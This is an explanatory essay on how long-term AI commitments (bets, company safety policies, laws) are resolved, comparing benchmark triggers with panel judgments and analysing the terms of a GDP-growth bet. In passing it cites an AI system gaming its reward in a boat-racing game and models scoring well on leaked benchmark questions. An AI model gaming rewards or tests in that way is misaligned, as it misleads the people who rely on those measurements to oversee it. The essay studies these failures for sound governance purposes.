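# Judge-resolved and mechanically resolved criteria in long-term AI commitments

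## Two ways to decide whether a commitment has come due

A long-term commitment about artificial intelligence is a promise, wager or legal duty that takes effect only if a stated condition comes true, often years after its makers wrote it. For example, two forecasters might bet on whether machines will do most office work by 2035. An AI company might promise stronger safeguards once its models reach a certain level of skill, or a parliament might impose duties on anyone who builds a model above a certain size. Somebody eventually has to decide whether the condition has come true, and that decision is called the commitment's resolution.

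There are two basic ways to decide whether a commitment has come due. Its makers can tie it to a fixed measurement, such as a test score or a published statistic, or they can have a person or body they trust judge whether what they had in mind has happened. Many real commitments combine the two.

### The five parts of a commitment

An AI company might promise, "We will stop training if AI can do our researchers' work." Training builds a model by running large amounts of data through it on specialised chips, so stopping would mean making no new models.

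The sentence has only two of the five parts that a commitment needs, a condition (AI can do the researchers' work) and a consequence (training stops). It lacks the evidence that will count, the decider who will weigh it, and the date on which anyone will check. A reader cannot tell whether the company will look every month or never, or whether the chief executive's opinion is enough. The promise does not yet have a usable trigger, which is the event or value that brings a commitment into effect.

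One way to fill the gaps is with a benchmark, a standard set of test problems with a scoring rule:

> We will stop training new models if, on 1 January of any year up to 2036, the public leaderboard of the Research Tasks Benchmark lists one of our models at 90% or higher.

That is a mechanical criterion: a condition that a fixed measurement from a named source settles, with no discretion. The decider is a clerk who reads a number off a web page. The same promise can go to a panel instead:

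> We will stop training new models if three outside scientists, meeting every January until 2036, find that our models could do the work of our research staff at a similar cost.

This is a judge-resolved criterion, in which a person or body decides whether the intended event has happened. The promise mentions cost because a model that replaced a researcher at a hundred times the salary would change little. Although this promise is invented, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the safety policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contains a similar criterion. One branch of its threshold for automated research applies "if we determine" that the models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.

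A panel also has to know how sure it must be that a commitment has come due. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, was uncertain whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely. That is a sensible answer, but training either stops or continues, so somebody has to decide in advance what the panel should do when the answer is "unlikely".

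A combined criterion uses a measurement for ordinary cases and a judge for the rest. The company could go by the score each January and call in the panel only if someone shows that the benchmark has broken. Polymarket, a site where people trade on the outcomes of events, works somewhat like this. According to the Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, those who settle a disputed market rely primarily on the written criteria but also consider the market's spirit and intent.

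A second distinction is between a commitment's wording, which is what the text literally means, and its purpose, which is what its makers wanted it to achieve. In the benchmark version, the wording concerns a score on a web page, while the purpose is presumably to keep AI from improving AI faster than people can check the results. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the makers care about.

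The choice between a judge and a measurement is separate from the choice between following a commitment's wording and following its purpose. The company could instruct its panel of judges to apply the text literally and ignore everything else, and many judges would prefer to work that way.

### Two ways for a resolution to go wrong

A condition can count as met when the event that the commitment's makers feared or hoped for has not happened (a false trigger), or as unmet when the event has happened (a missed trigger).

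Suppose that in January 2029 the company's best model passes the threshold with a score of 91% but can't do the laboratory's work. The questions may have leaked into its training data, or the tasks may be short and tidy, while a researcher's hardest work is deciding which question deserves the next six months. The company would then stop training unnecessarily. It could also miss the threshold with a model that has taken over the laboratory's work but scores 88% because an eighth of the benchmark's problems have faulty answer keys. Training would then continue in the situation where the commitment was meant to stop it.

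Answer keys are sometimes faulty. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, many of the tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions. On a test like that, a model may be unable to reach a 90% threshold without cheating. Anthropic gave both errors as its reason for dropping tests fixed in advance from its policy in 2024, writing that such tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative".

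A trigger can also be missed because a website is updated late. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, describes a prediction market on when a US government shutdown would end, which was resolved using one agency's website. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the site didn't change until the 13th, so traders who had picked the 12th lost.

Panels make both errors too, and theirs are harder to see. In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Most of its tests of autonomous work were no longer informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey's weaknesses. The key question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer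 was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 could have chosen that answer while believing the chance was 40%. Five of them at first gave higher answers, and Anthropic followed up only with those five to clarify what they meant.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the months the model had already been in public use. The verdict was therefore probably right, but the procedure behind it could easily have missed a trigger, and a reader who saw only the verdict would not have known that.

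No wording can rule out both false triggers and missed ones. If the company raises its threshold from 90% to 95%, it will stop unnecessarily less often but will more often fail to stop when it should. Likewise, a panel that must be "certain" will have fewer false triggers but miss more real ones than a panel that must find the event "more likely than not". The right standard depends on how much harm each mistake does, which varies a great deal between a bet and a law.

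### Why long horizons make both errors likelier

Measures become less useful over time. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 widely used text benchmarks and called a benchmark saturated when its scores could no longer separate the best models. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the result of that division, and it approaches 1 as the top models' scores converge. The index was 0.7 or higher on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, meaning that the best model led the fifth-best by less than about 0.6 standard errors.

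The exact share depends heavily on how the formula counts questions. To keep very large tests from dominating, it treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. When the full number was used instead, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same band of saturation, though their ranking hardly changed. Akhtar and colleagues also found saturation in 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those over five, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 43% is the worrying figure for a ten-year promise. Keeping the test questions secret made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

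If the leading models' scores cluster at 97%, a 90% trigger goes off for one model after another, whether or not any of them could run a laboratory. If the scores cluster at 70%, the trigger may never go off. Anthropic (2026) describes a similar problem in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not establish that the risk is high. Laboratory trials would be more informative, but they take so long that stronger models are out before the results arrive.

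Developers may also stop using a measure. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it planned to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that evades gene-synthesis companies' screening, because it doubted that the scores were meaningful proxies for designs that would work. Dropping a test for that reason is good scientific practice, but it would leave any commitment that named the score without a result to check.

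The meanings of words also drift. "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, can mean a system that matches an ordinary person at most mental tasks or one that outperforms whole professions, yet for years OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract in which rights depended on the term. Plainer language can be ambiguous too. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a threshold about compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress in what AI can do or doubling researchers' productivity. Researchers who work twice as fast may not double the rate of progress, because they may still wait just as long for their experiments to run. Anthropic (2026) settled on the first reading in a new version about five weeks later. Readers could still ask the people who wrote the threshold what they meant, but that may not be possible in 2036.

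The judge named in a long-term commitment may no longer exist when the commitment has to be judged. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which many people would once have trusted to referee a question about advanced AI, closed in 2024. A leaderboard run by a few graduate students, which a mechanically resolved criterion might depend on, is even more fragile.

The parties' interests also change as the date approaches. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the company's first policy, of 2023, committed it to pausing development if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next level of capability. In the present version, its promises to delay depend on where competitors stand. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful will set the pace. This may well be right, but the argument also becomes more persuasive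 to a company as stopping becomes more expensive, and a judge who works for the company hears it from colleagues.

This happens in other fields too, but it happens faster in AI. When Anthropic wrote that first policy, language models were essentially chat programs. By early 2026, they could write and run code and operate a computer through long tasks. A condition written for chat programs had to fit these newer systems within three years.

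### Bets, company policies and laws

Commitments about AI turn up mainly in three settings, and the same flaw in drafting has very different effects in each.

| Setting | Who decides | Who can change the text | What a wrong result costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | The two sides, or a referee they accept | Both sides together | The stake and some reputation |
| Company safety policy | Usually the company | The company | Needless delay for the company, or a danger that falls largely on outsiders |
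| Law | A regulator, then the courts | The legislature, or an agency with its authority | Burdens on harmless projects, or a public without the protection it was due |

Bets are the simplest example. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, runs Long Bets, a website for public wagers on predictions spanning at least two years. Both sides pay at the start. The foundation's *Long Bets 02013 Update* (2013) explains that the money goes to a charity of the winner's choice, and reports the foundation's judgments on several bets. *Long Term Bets*, a blog post by someone who has used the site, adds that the foundation keeps half the investment returns, and that in exchange bettors get, among other things, someone to review their terms and resolve disagreements.

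That review is useful because turning an opinion into a condition takes a long time, even when both sides are willing to bet. *The AI Bookie* (2020), a column of wagers from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, describes a bet, which the parties had begun drafting a year earlier, on whether machine learning will outgrow its need for hand-labelled data.

Company safety policies centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. One organisation usually holds every role under such a policy. At Anthropic, for example, a designated officer makes the judgment calls on how to interpret the policy. That officer and the chief executive propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and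 July 2026.

Anthropic also decides whether its own models have crossed the research threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as "far from substituting" for the research staff. Anthropic decided that the newer Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either, but the writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he pointed to a METR estimate that AI was already speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3, while the second branch of the threshold concerns a doubling in the pace of progress. Under the policy, outside reviewers can publish criticism of the company's risk reports but cannot overrule the company.

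Laws take the decision away from the company, and lawmakers have so far relied on training compute, which is easier to measure than a model's ability. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to build a model. Each is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, set a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 3 × 10²² in a year, so a model at that threshold needs about 320 such chips running for a year, or about 3,800 for a month.

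A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, but nobody can estimate a panel's verdict that early. Compute measures the size of the training effort and is only a rough indicator of what the model can do, so an efficient model below the threshold may be more dangerous than an inefficient one above it. Two bettors who noticed such a mismatch could quickly agree on a better number. Companies and the public must accept the number in the statute until a legislature, or an agency with the power to do so, changes it.

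## How to decide how much to fix in advance

A legislature that puts a compute threshold in a statute makes most of the decisions before anyone builds the model, while one that bans "unreasonably dangerous" models leaves nearly all of them to the courts. There are many options between these, and lawyers and economists were debating how to choose among them long before anyone wrote commitments about AI. Their work is mostly about cost, but for a promise that comes due once, in 2045, cost matters less than the chance that the chosen measurement will have lost its meaning by then.

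### Rules, standards and frequency of use

Legal scholars distinguish rules, whose content is decided before anyone acts, from standards, whose content is mostly decided afterwards, when a court applies them. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a judge decides after the fact what counts as excessive.

Legal economist Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules usually take more work to write, because someone has to study roads, cars and accidents to arrive at a speed limit of 55 mph. Standards take more work to use, because every court has to decide what speed was excessive on a particular road in particular weather, and every driver has to guess what a court would decide.

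The choice then depends on how often people will use the result. The legislature does the study once, which saves a little work each time a driver or a court relies on it. Suppose a rule takes R hours to write and r hours per use, and a standard takes S hours to write and s hours per use. The rule takes less time overall once the number of uses exceeds (R − S)/(s − r). In an invented example, if a rule takes 200 hours to write and one hour per use, and a standard takes 20 hours to write and ten hours per use, they break even at 20 uses.

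Speed limits and instructions for software agents both pass that test easily. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) considers an AI agent that carries out transactions with many counterparties within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each one. It proposes that the responsible person write down the judgment in advance and that the system send only certain classes of act back for a human decision, which lets one person govern far more acts.

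Kaplow also separated the timing of a decision from its level of detail. Rules can be very detailed, as tax codes are, despite the common complaint that they are crude, and a court applying "excessive speed" might look only at the speedometer. An AI threshold may therefore be crude only because its drafters stopped early. Specifying ten measurements takes more work than specifying one, and on Kaplow's reasoning the extra work is worthwhile only if people will use the result often enough.

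### What changes when a commitment applies once

A bet on whether machines will do most office work by 2035 resolves only once. In the invented example, one use takes 201 hours under the rule and 30 under the standard, so the frequency argument strongly favours a judge. The drafting work is also certain and must be done now, whereas the hearing may never happen, because the bettors may agree on who won.

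Counting only resolutions is misleading, though, because people also consult commitments before they act, and Kaplow included the cost to individuals of finding out what the law requires. A company that has promised to stop training at a certain level of ability has to check the promise before each new model, and its investors and competitors will also want to know what it means. The promise could be consulted hundreds of times even if its condition is met only once or never. People rarely need to consult a private bet before it is settled. The frequency argument therefore still applies to most laws and many company policies, but hardly at all to bets.

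Frequency is also a weak guide wherever the stakes are high. If stopping would cost a company $500 million, it would be foolish to choose a panel over a benchmark to save 171 hours of work. Frequency shows which method takes less work, but for a commitment of this size, it matters far more which method is right more often.

If a criterion will be applied only once, there is also no chance to learn from earlier uses. Scott and Triantis (2006) note in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* that when courts interpret a vague term, their decisions narrow what it can mean in later contracts. A standard in regular use gradually becomes more like a rule. Legislatures can likewise fix a speed limit that has worked badly. A panel that first meets in 2045 will have no earlier decisions to follow, and nobody will have tested a threshold that is first applied that year.

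### Paying for the answer now or later

Scott and Triantis studied business contracts, where the parties can spend money on drafting or risk spending it on a lawsuit. They start from the fact that a court never observes the truth directly, so it has to rely on evidence about a proxy. If a contract calls for a ten-pound widget, the parties have already chosen weight as the proxy, and the court only has to decide whose measurement to accept. If the contract calls for a widget of "merchantable quality", the court first has to decide whether weight matters. Vague wording postpones the choice of a proxy and leaves it to the court.

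A court had to make that choice in *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1978). The brewer Falstaff had bought most of the distribution network of another brewer, Ballantine. It agreed to pay a royalty of 50 cents on each barrel sold over six years and to use its "best efforts" to keep sales high. When the seller sued, the trial judge compared those efforts with the sales of Rheingold and Schaefer, two breweries of roughly similar size and location. The parties had not needed to choose a benchmark when they signed. A panel asked in 2036 whether AI can do a laboratory's work would probably choose its benchmark in the same way, and could use tests that nobody has invented yet.

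Economists had predicted that businesses would avoid terms that a court can't easily verify, but Scott and Triantis found that such terms are common. Of 24,965 contracts in one database, 53% contained a "reasonable" term and 17% included a promise of "best efforts".

Whether the parties or the court should choose the proxy depends on what each knows and when. At signing, the parties know their business better than any court, and both gain from a good choice. By the time of a dispute they know even more, but each wants the measure that favours its own side. The court is neutral and has hindsight. Scott and Triantis conclude that parties should fix the proxy when their private knowledge matters most, and leave it to the court when the best proxy depends heavily on how events turn out. But hindsight helps only if the uncertainty clears up before the promisor has to act. For example, a company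 deciding in 2030 whether to build a data centre can't use what a panel will learn in 2036.

In *Eastern Air Lines v. Gulf Oil* (1975), the parties had fixed their proxy early. Their long-term jet fuel contract tied the price to the listing for one type of crude oil in Platts Oilgram, a trade publication. The listing was easy to check and was a sensible choice when they signed. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, government regulation caused the listing to stop tracking the market price of crude, and the court declined to choose a substitute.

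The makers of an AI commitment would lose less private knowledge by waiting than an airline and an oil company would have. They may know what they fear, but they have little idea which test will detect it in twenty years. By Scott and Triantis's criterion, that favours leaving the choice of test open.

### Why some cases always escape the text

More careful drafting would help only up to a point. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reviews why almost nobody writes a complete contract, one that says what should happen in every possible situation. People can't think of everything, and thinking takes time and effort. Some facts can't be proved to a court at a reasonable cost. Parties also leave gaps deliberately, because they expect someone with better information to fill them later.

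Designers of AI systems face much the same limits when they write a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to collect them by circling the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call errors of this kind "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

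A mechanical criterion, like a reward function, gives no weight to anything it doesn't measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that is rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A person paid per box walks around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because people understand that contracts carry unwritten obligations, which lawyers call implied terms. A judge can read such a term into an AI commitment, while a clerk reading a leaderboard can't. For example, a judge could rule that a benchmark score doesn't count if the answers were in the model's training data.

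Implied terms don't settle everything. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out, breaking the vase may be the right thing to do if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, and the answer may change again if the vase is sacred. Parties to an ordinary contract can rely on courts and shared customs to resolve such cases. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that legal rules are understood to be incomplete, and that legal systems maintain institutions to apply them. Two people making a bet have no such institution unless they find one, and it has to last as long as the bet.

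### A worked example: how long a measurement stays the better choice

Suppose, for illustration, that each year a proxy has an 8% chance of no longer measuring what it was chosen to measure, and that it gives the wrong answer from then on. The chance that it has failed by year t is 1 − 0.92ᵗ, which is 22% after 3 years, 57% after 10 and 81% after 20. If a judge would be wrong 25% of the time in any year, the proxy is the better choice only while its chance of failure is below 25%, which is for the first ln 0.75 / ln 0.92, or about 3.5, years.

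Several small risks can produce a failure rate of 8% a year. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks that AI models have outgrown from those that few developers use and those that no longer separate one model from another. If these three kinds of failure are independent and each has a slightly under 3% chance of occurring in a given year, the chance of at least one is about 8%.

The real failure rate for AI benchmarks could be higher. Akhtar and colleagues found that 43% of the newest benchmarks and 55% of the oldest were saturated. If every saturated benchmark had failed, the first figure would imply a rate of roughly 25% a year or more, and the second a rate of at most about 15%. No constant rate fits both figures, possibly because weak tests saturate sooner than good ones. But counting every saturated benchmark as a failure overstates the rate. As Akhtar and colleagues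 note, a valid benchmark may be saturated because models have solved the task, and in that case a 90% trigger would have gone off correctly.

The judge's reliability can also decline, for instance as experts fall behind. Suppose the judge's chance of being right starts at 75% and shrinks by 3% of its value each year, while the proxy's shrinks by 8%. The judge then overtakes the proxy after 5.4 years. If both shrink by 8% a year, the judge never overtakes the proxy.

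With the 3% decay, after 20 years the proxy would be right only 19% of the time and the judge 41%. Both are worse than a coin toss, so the assumptions are too harsh. Even a leaderboard that has lost its meaning will sometimes be right by luck. The table shows how much the result changes if a failed method is right half the time.

| Assumptions | When the judge becomes the better choice |
|---|---|
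| Proxy fails at 8% a year; judge always errs 25% of the time | 3.5 years |
| Same, but the judge errs 10% of the time | 1.3 years |
| Same as the first row, but the judge's reliability shrinks by 3% a year | 5.4 years |
| Same as the first row, but a failed proxy is right half the time | 8.3 years |
| Judge has a 3% chance of failing each year; a failed judge or proxy is right half the time | 13.1 years |

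Under the last row's assumptions, the proxy is wrong 41% of the time after 20 years and the judge is wrong 36% of the time. That improvement may not be worth the cost of a panel. Over long periods, the judge's starting accuracy matters less than whether the judge will stay accurate longer than the proxy.

These figures treat a false trigger and a missed one as equally bad. Suppose instead that a missed trigger does four times as much harm, that there is a 50% chance the event has happened, and that the judge errs 25% of the time in either direction. If a failed benchmark is stuck on "met" because every new model passes it, its only errors are false triggers, and it remains a better choice than the judge at any horizon. If it is stuck on "unmet" because faulty questions keep every score below the threshold, the judge is the better choice after 4.5 years.

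A useless benchmark can be better than a fairly good judge if missed triggers are harmful enough. A benchmark stuck on "met" amounts to a promise to stop whatever happens, and in that case stopping is better than relying on a judge who would overlook a quarter of the real cases. The makers of the commitment could improve the judge's results by asking for a decision to stop on weaker evidence. They could also choose a measurement that is likely to fail in the less harmful direction.

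### How the method changes behaviour beforehand

Error rates describe only the day of the decision, but a commitment also affects what people do in the years before it. A fixed number helps them plan because everyone can see what it requires. Vague wording can be read in several ways. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports inconsistent judgments caused by differences in how models interpret the written principles that developers use to train AI models. Human panels may well have the same problem.

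Scott and Triantis show that a judge who is often wrong can still deter cheating. In their example, a seller can save $200 by giving a widget a cheap finish but owes $400 if a court finds a breach. If the court catches 75% of cheap finishes, a seller who cheats faces expected damages of $300. As long as the court wrongly condemns fewer than 25% of good finishes, an honest seller faces less than $100, so honesty is more profitable. Slightly more frequent errors can reverse this result. If the court is wrong 30% of the time in both directions, the difference in expected damages falls to $160, less than the $200 saved, and cheating pays. Uncertainty about what counts as a breach can also make people too careful, because they may spend extra to be sure of complying, though some of that extra care may be welcome with a dangerous technology.

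Fixed measurements are also less open to pressure than a panel's judgment. If a panel's ruling would cost a company $500 million, the people who would lose the money will lobby the panel heavily, but their lobbying can't change a published score. This protection does little if the company can rewrite the threshold whenever it likes.

The main argument for leaving criteria to a judge is that people can game a target they know in advance. Scott and Triantis borrow an example from the economist Canice Prendergast: baseball teams rarely pay players per home run, because a player might then try for one when the team needs something else. Bonuses for being named Most Valuable Player are more common, since they depend on experts' view of the player's whole performance. A vague standard has a similar effect, because someone who doesn't know which proxy a court will choose may do best by doing the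 job, and has less reason to rig any one piece of evidence. They may still spend money on predicting the court's choice.

An AI company can train a model on questions like those in a named benchmark, but it can't easily prepare for a test that a panel will choose in 2036. Because of gaming, a proxy's failure rate also depends partly on the consequences the makers attach to it. If a score decides whether a company may keep training, 15% a year could be more realistic than 8%, and a judge who errs 25% of the time would be the better choice in less than two years. For a bet on a government statistic that neither side can influence, the rate might be 2%, and the statistic would be more reliable than the same judge for about 14 years.

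## How to write a fixed trigger that still works years later

In August 2026, five people spent two days on X agreeing how to settle a bet on whether AI will soon make the US economy grow explosively. The philosopher William MacAskill, with Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, staked $60,000 that real GDP per person (the value of what a country produces, corrected for inflation and divided by its population) will rise by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. At these odds, the fast-growth side breaks even if it has a 20% chance of winning (60,000/300,000).

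*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records short terms that deal with most of the problems a fixed trigger can run into. The drafter of such a trigger has to choose a proxy, name the data series and its publisher, fix the baseline, say which revision of the data counts, set the date, allow for near misses and decide what happens if the data disappear.

### The proxy

The bettors disagreed about whether AI will transform the economy. GDP per person is a sensible proxy for that because it covers the whole economy and neither side can influence it.

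A drafter can check for missed triggers by imagining that the event has happened and asking whether the number would meet the criterion. If output per person grew by 14% a year for seven years, it would multiply by 2.5, which most people would call explosive, and Moll and Ho would still win. The drafter can check for false triggers by imagining that the number has moved and asking what besides the event could have moved it. The bet's title mentions AI, but the criterion doesn't require AI to be the cause.

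A missed trigger is a bigger risk in a bet on an AI market crash. Remmelt and Marcus, two users of the Effective Altruism Forum, bet $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. They defined a crash as at least two of three events: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at the chip maker Nvidia. Remmelt, who bet on the crash, thought it would most plausibly hit investment and could leave subscription revenue mostly intact, so he could lose the bet even if the crash happened.

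Proxies for AI itself range from inputs, such as training compute, which some laws use, to effects, such as a doubling in the pace of progress, which Anthropic's policy uses. Drafters can check them all the same way.

### The data series and its publisher

"US growth" can mean several numbers. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026). That headline figure scales up one quarter's growth to a full year. Output per person in the same quarter was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to *Real gross domestic product per capita* on FRED, a database where the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes official statistics.

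The bettors avoided this confusion by naming the agency, the table and the series code, A939RX. They were right to name the original publisher rather than a site that republishes its data. *US Real GDP Per Capita*, a page on a data website, gives $71,770.72 for September 2026 and labels the figure as 2012 dollars, although the official series uses 2017 dollars. The label is probably out of date, but someone settling a $300,000 bet shouldn't have to guess which base year the figure uses.

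A drafter also has to check what the series counts. MacAskill added a clause under which only human beings count as population. Without it, if official statistics ever counted AI systems as people, a boom that created millions of them could lower output per person and so go undetected. The clause doesn't specify a source for the human population if BEA stops using a human-only count. It also doesn't rule out a rise caused by population loss. If the population fell by 13% and output stayed the same, output per person would rise by 15%.

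### The baseline

Growth usually means growth since a year ago, so a deep recession makes the following year look spectacular. Moll's side could have lost to an ordinary recovery. Moll therefore proposed comparing each quarter with the previous peak, which is the highest quarterly figure recorded up to a year before. If y(Q) is real GDP per person in quarter Q, the fast-growth side wins when

y(Q) / max{y(t) : t ≤ Q − 4} ≥ 1.15.

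Here are two invented quarters in which output per person is at least 15% higher than a year earlier. Only one of them qualifies.

| | After steady growth | After a recession |
|---|---|---|
| Previous peak | $78,000 | $78,000 |
| 2030, third quarter | $78,000 | $70,000 |
| 2031, third quarter | $90,500 | $81,000 |
| Growth since a year earlier | 16.0% | 15.7% |
| Growth above the previous peak | 16.0% | 3.8% |
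| Result | Fast-growth side wins | Bet continues |

This clause can delay when a real boom qualifies. If AI raised output by 20% in a year from 5% below the peak, it would end 14% above the peak (0.95 × 1.20 = 1.14) and wouldn't qualify. If the boom continued, it would probably qualify a quarter or two later, so the delay matters mainly near the end of 2033.

A bigger gap concerns the dollars used to measure output. BEA makes a comprehensive update of its accounts about every five years, most recently in 2023 (BEA 2025), so there will probably be at least one more before the bet ends. These updates can change the reference year, the year whose prices BEA uses to express real output. If BEA moved to a year in which prices were 20% higher, every figure in the series would rise by about 20% without any growth. Someone who compared a new figure with a peak recorded before the change would wrongly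 conclude that the fast-growth side had won. The bettors wrote that the series is "currently" in 2017 dollars, so they expected a change, but they didn't add the one sentence needed to require that both figures come from the same release.

### The revision and the date

Agencies revise official statistics after publication, sometimes years later. BEA first estimated that GDP grew at an annual rate of 1.4% in the fourth quarter of 2025, then lowered the figure to 0.5% in *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). BEA's 2026 annual update covered every quarter back to the start of 2021, according to its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026).

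Under the bet, any BEA release that shows a qualifying quarter settles the bet immediately, and later revisions don't reopen it. Without that rule, the losing side could ask for its money back after each September's revisions. The rule does favour the fast-growth side, which wins if even one release shows a qualifying quarter. For example, a quarter first reported at 14% would settle the bet if BEA revised it to 16% two years later.

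A trigger also needs an end date for the period that counts and a date when people stop waiting for data. In the bet, the last quarter that counts is the fourth quarter of 2033, and the no-fast-growth side wins if BEA's first estimate for that quarter, expected in early 2034, doesn't change the result. It was wise to tie the second date to a publication rather than the calendar, because publications can be delayed. After the US government shutdown of 2025, BEA published its first estimate for the fourth quarter about three weeks late.

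### Near misses

If the first estimate were 15.1%, a small revision could reverse the result. The bettors therefore added a near-miss band around the threshold. If the first estimate falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, they settle the bet using BEA's third estimate for the quarter.

The band should be wider than the usual error in the measurement. The cut from 1.4% to 0.5% was in annual rates, so it lowered output for the quarter by only about 0.2%. At growth of 15%, a revision of that size would move the result by less than 0.3 percentage points. A band of half a point on either side is therefore about twice as wide as one such revision requires. However, revisions could be much larger in an exploding economy, because early estimates rely partly on past trends.

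A band still has hard cutoffs. A first estimate of 15.6% settles the bet even if the third estimate would have been 14.9%. But that mistake requires an error of more than half a point, whereas without a band an error of a tenth of a point could be enough.

The further check also has to exist. Because of the government shutdown, BEA published two GDP estimates for the third quarter of 2025 instead of three, and called neither of them the third. BEA (2025) announced that the second, the "updated estimate", would be equivalent to a third estimate, and an arbiter would surely accept that. Still, the bettors could have avoided the question by writing "the third estimate, or whatever BEA publishes in its place".

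A company can use the number of questions in a benchmark to calculate the width of a band. A model that scores 90% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points. Two standard errors on either side give a band from roughly 87% to 93%. If a model scores within the band, the company could test it again on new questions.

### The fallback clause

A fallback clause sets out what happens if the named measure no longer exists. If the result is disputed or ambiguous, for instance because BEA has abandoned the series, the growth bet goes to a neutral arbiter whom the parties will choose later. By then each side can guess which candidates favour it, and the terms include no procedure for what happens if they can't agree.

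The payments also depend on a second series, the consumer price index, which adjusts the stakes, set in August 2026 dollars, for inflation and has no fallback of its own. No one holds the money in the meantime, so the arrangement relies on the bettors' reputations. That may be enough for five people who promised in public, but a company's safety promise to strangers would need more than reputation.

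### Seven triggers instead of one

In 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu used a bundle of measurements to bet against people who thought dangerously capable AI might be only a few years away. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed seven milestones and offered to bet that no more than one would occur by January 2026, at even odds, or by January 2030, at 3:1. Two people accepted. For the 2030 version, Barnett and Besiroglu staked $500 against $1,500 from Nathan Helm-Burger, who needed to be more than 75% sure that at least two milestones would occur to expect a profit.

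| Milestone | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | GPT-4 averaged 86.4% in 2023, but an average doesn't show that every subject passed |
| A training run of over 10³⁰ FLOP, or one whose hardware would cost $1 billion at cloud prices | No known run came close to 10³⁰ FLOP by 2026; the cost condition depends on the prices used |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Google reported 91.1% in 2024 |
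| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS, at the first attempt | Models improved enormously, but developers largely moved to other tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably handles a dishwasher at close to human speed | Not met by 2025 |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles in Tesla's self-driving mode | Not met by 2025 |

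Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, long before either date. Barnett didn't think he had lost yet, but he expected to, and he thought any win would probably be on a technicality.

Barnett and Besiroglu had excluded results from models that had seen test questions in training. Developers rarely publish their training data, and researchers later found signs that models had seen MATH problems. A stubborn bettor could have rejected the MATH result in 2026 on this technicality and argued that only the Olympiad milestone had clearly occurred. Excluding such results is sensible, but it makes a fixed measurement depend on facts that outsiders can't check.

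The main fault was the choice of proxies. Barnett had relied on MATH's reputation for difficulty, but a Google model passed 50% within months of the bet. Barnett then downloaded the problems and found that a large share were simple exercises in applying a formula. An hour with the questions before the bet would have revealed this. The earlier record of 6.9%, which had made the test look so hard, came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already old model.

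Even after conceding, Barnett gave 2047 as his median date for AI that radically changes human life. So he thought the milestones were being met well before the event he cared about. AI progress since then has fit his opponents' view better than his.

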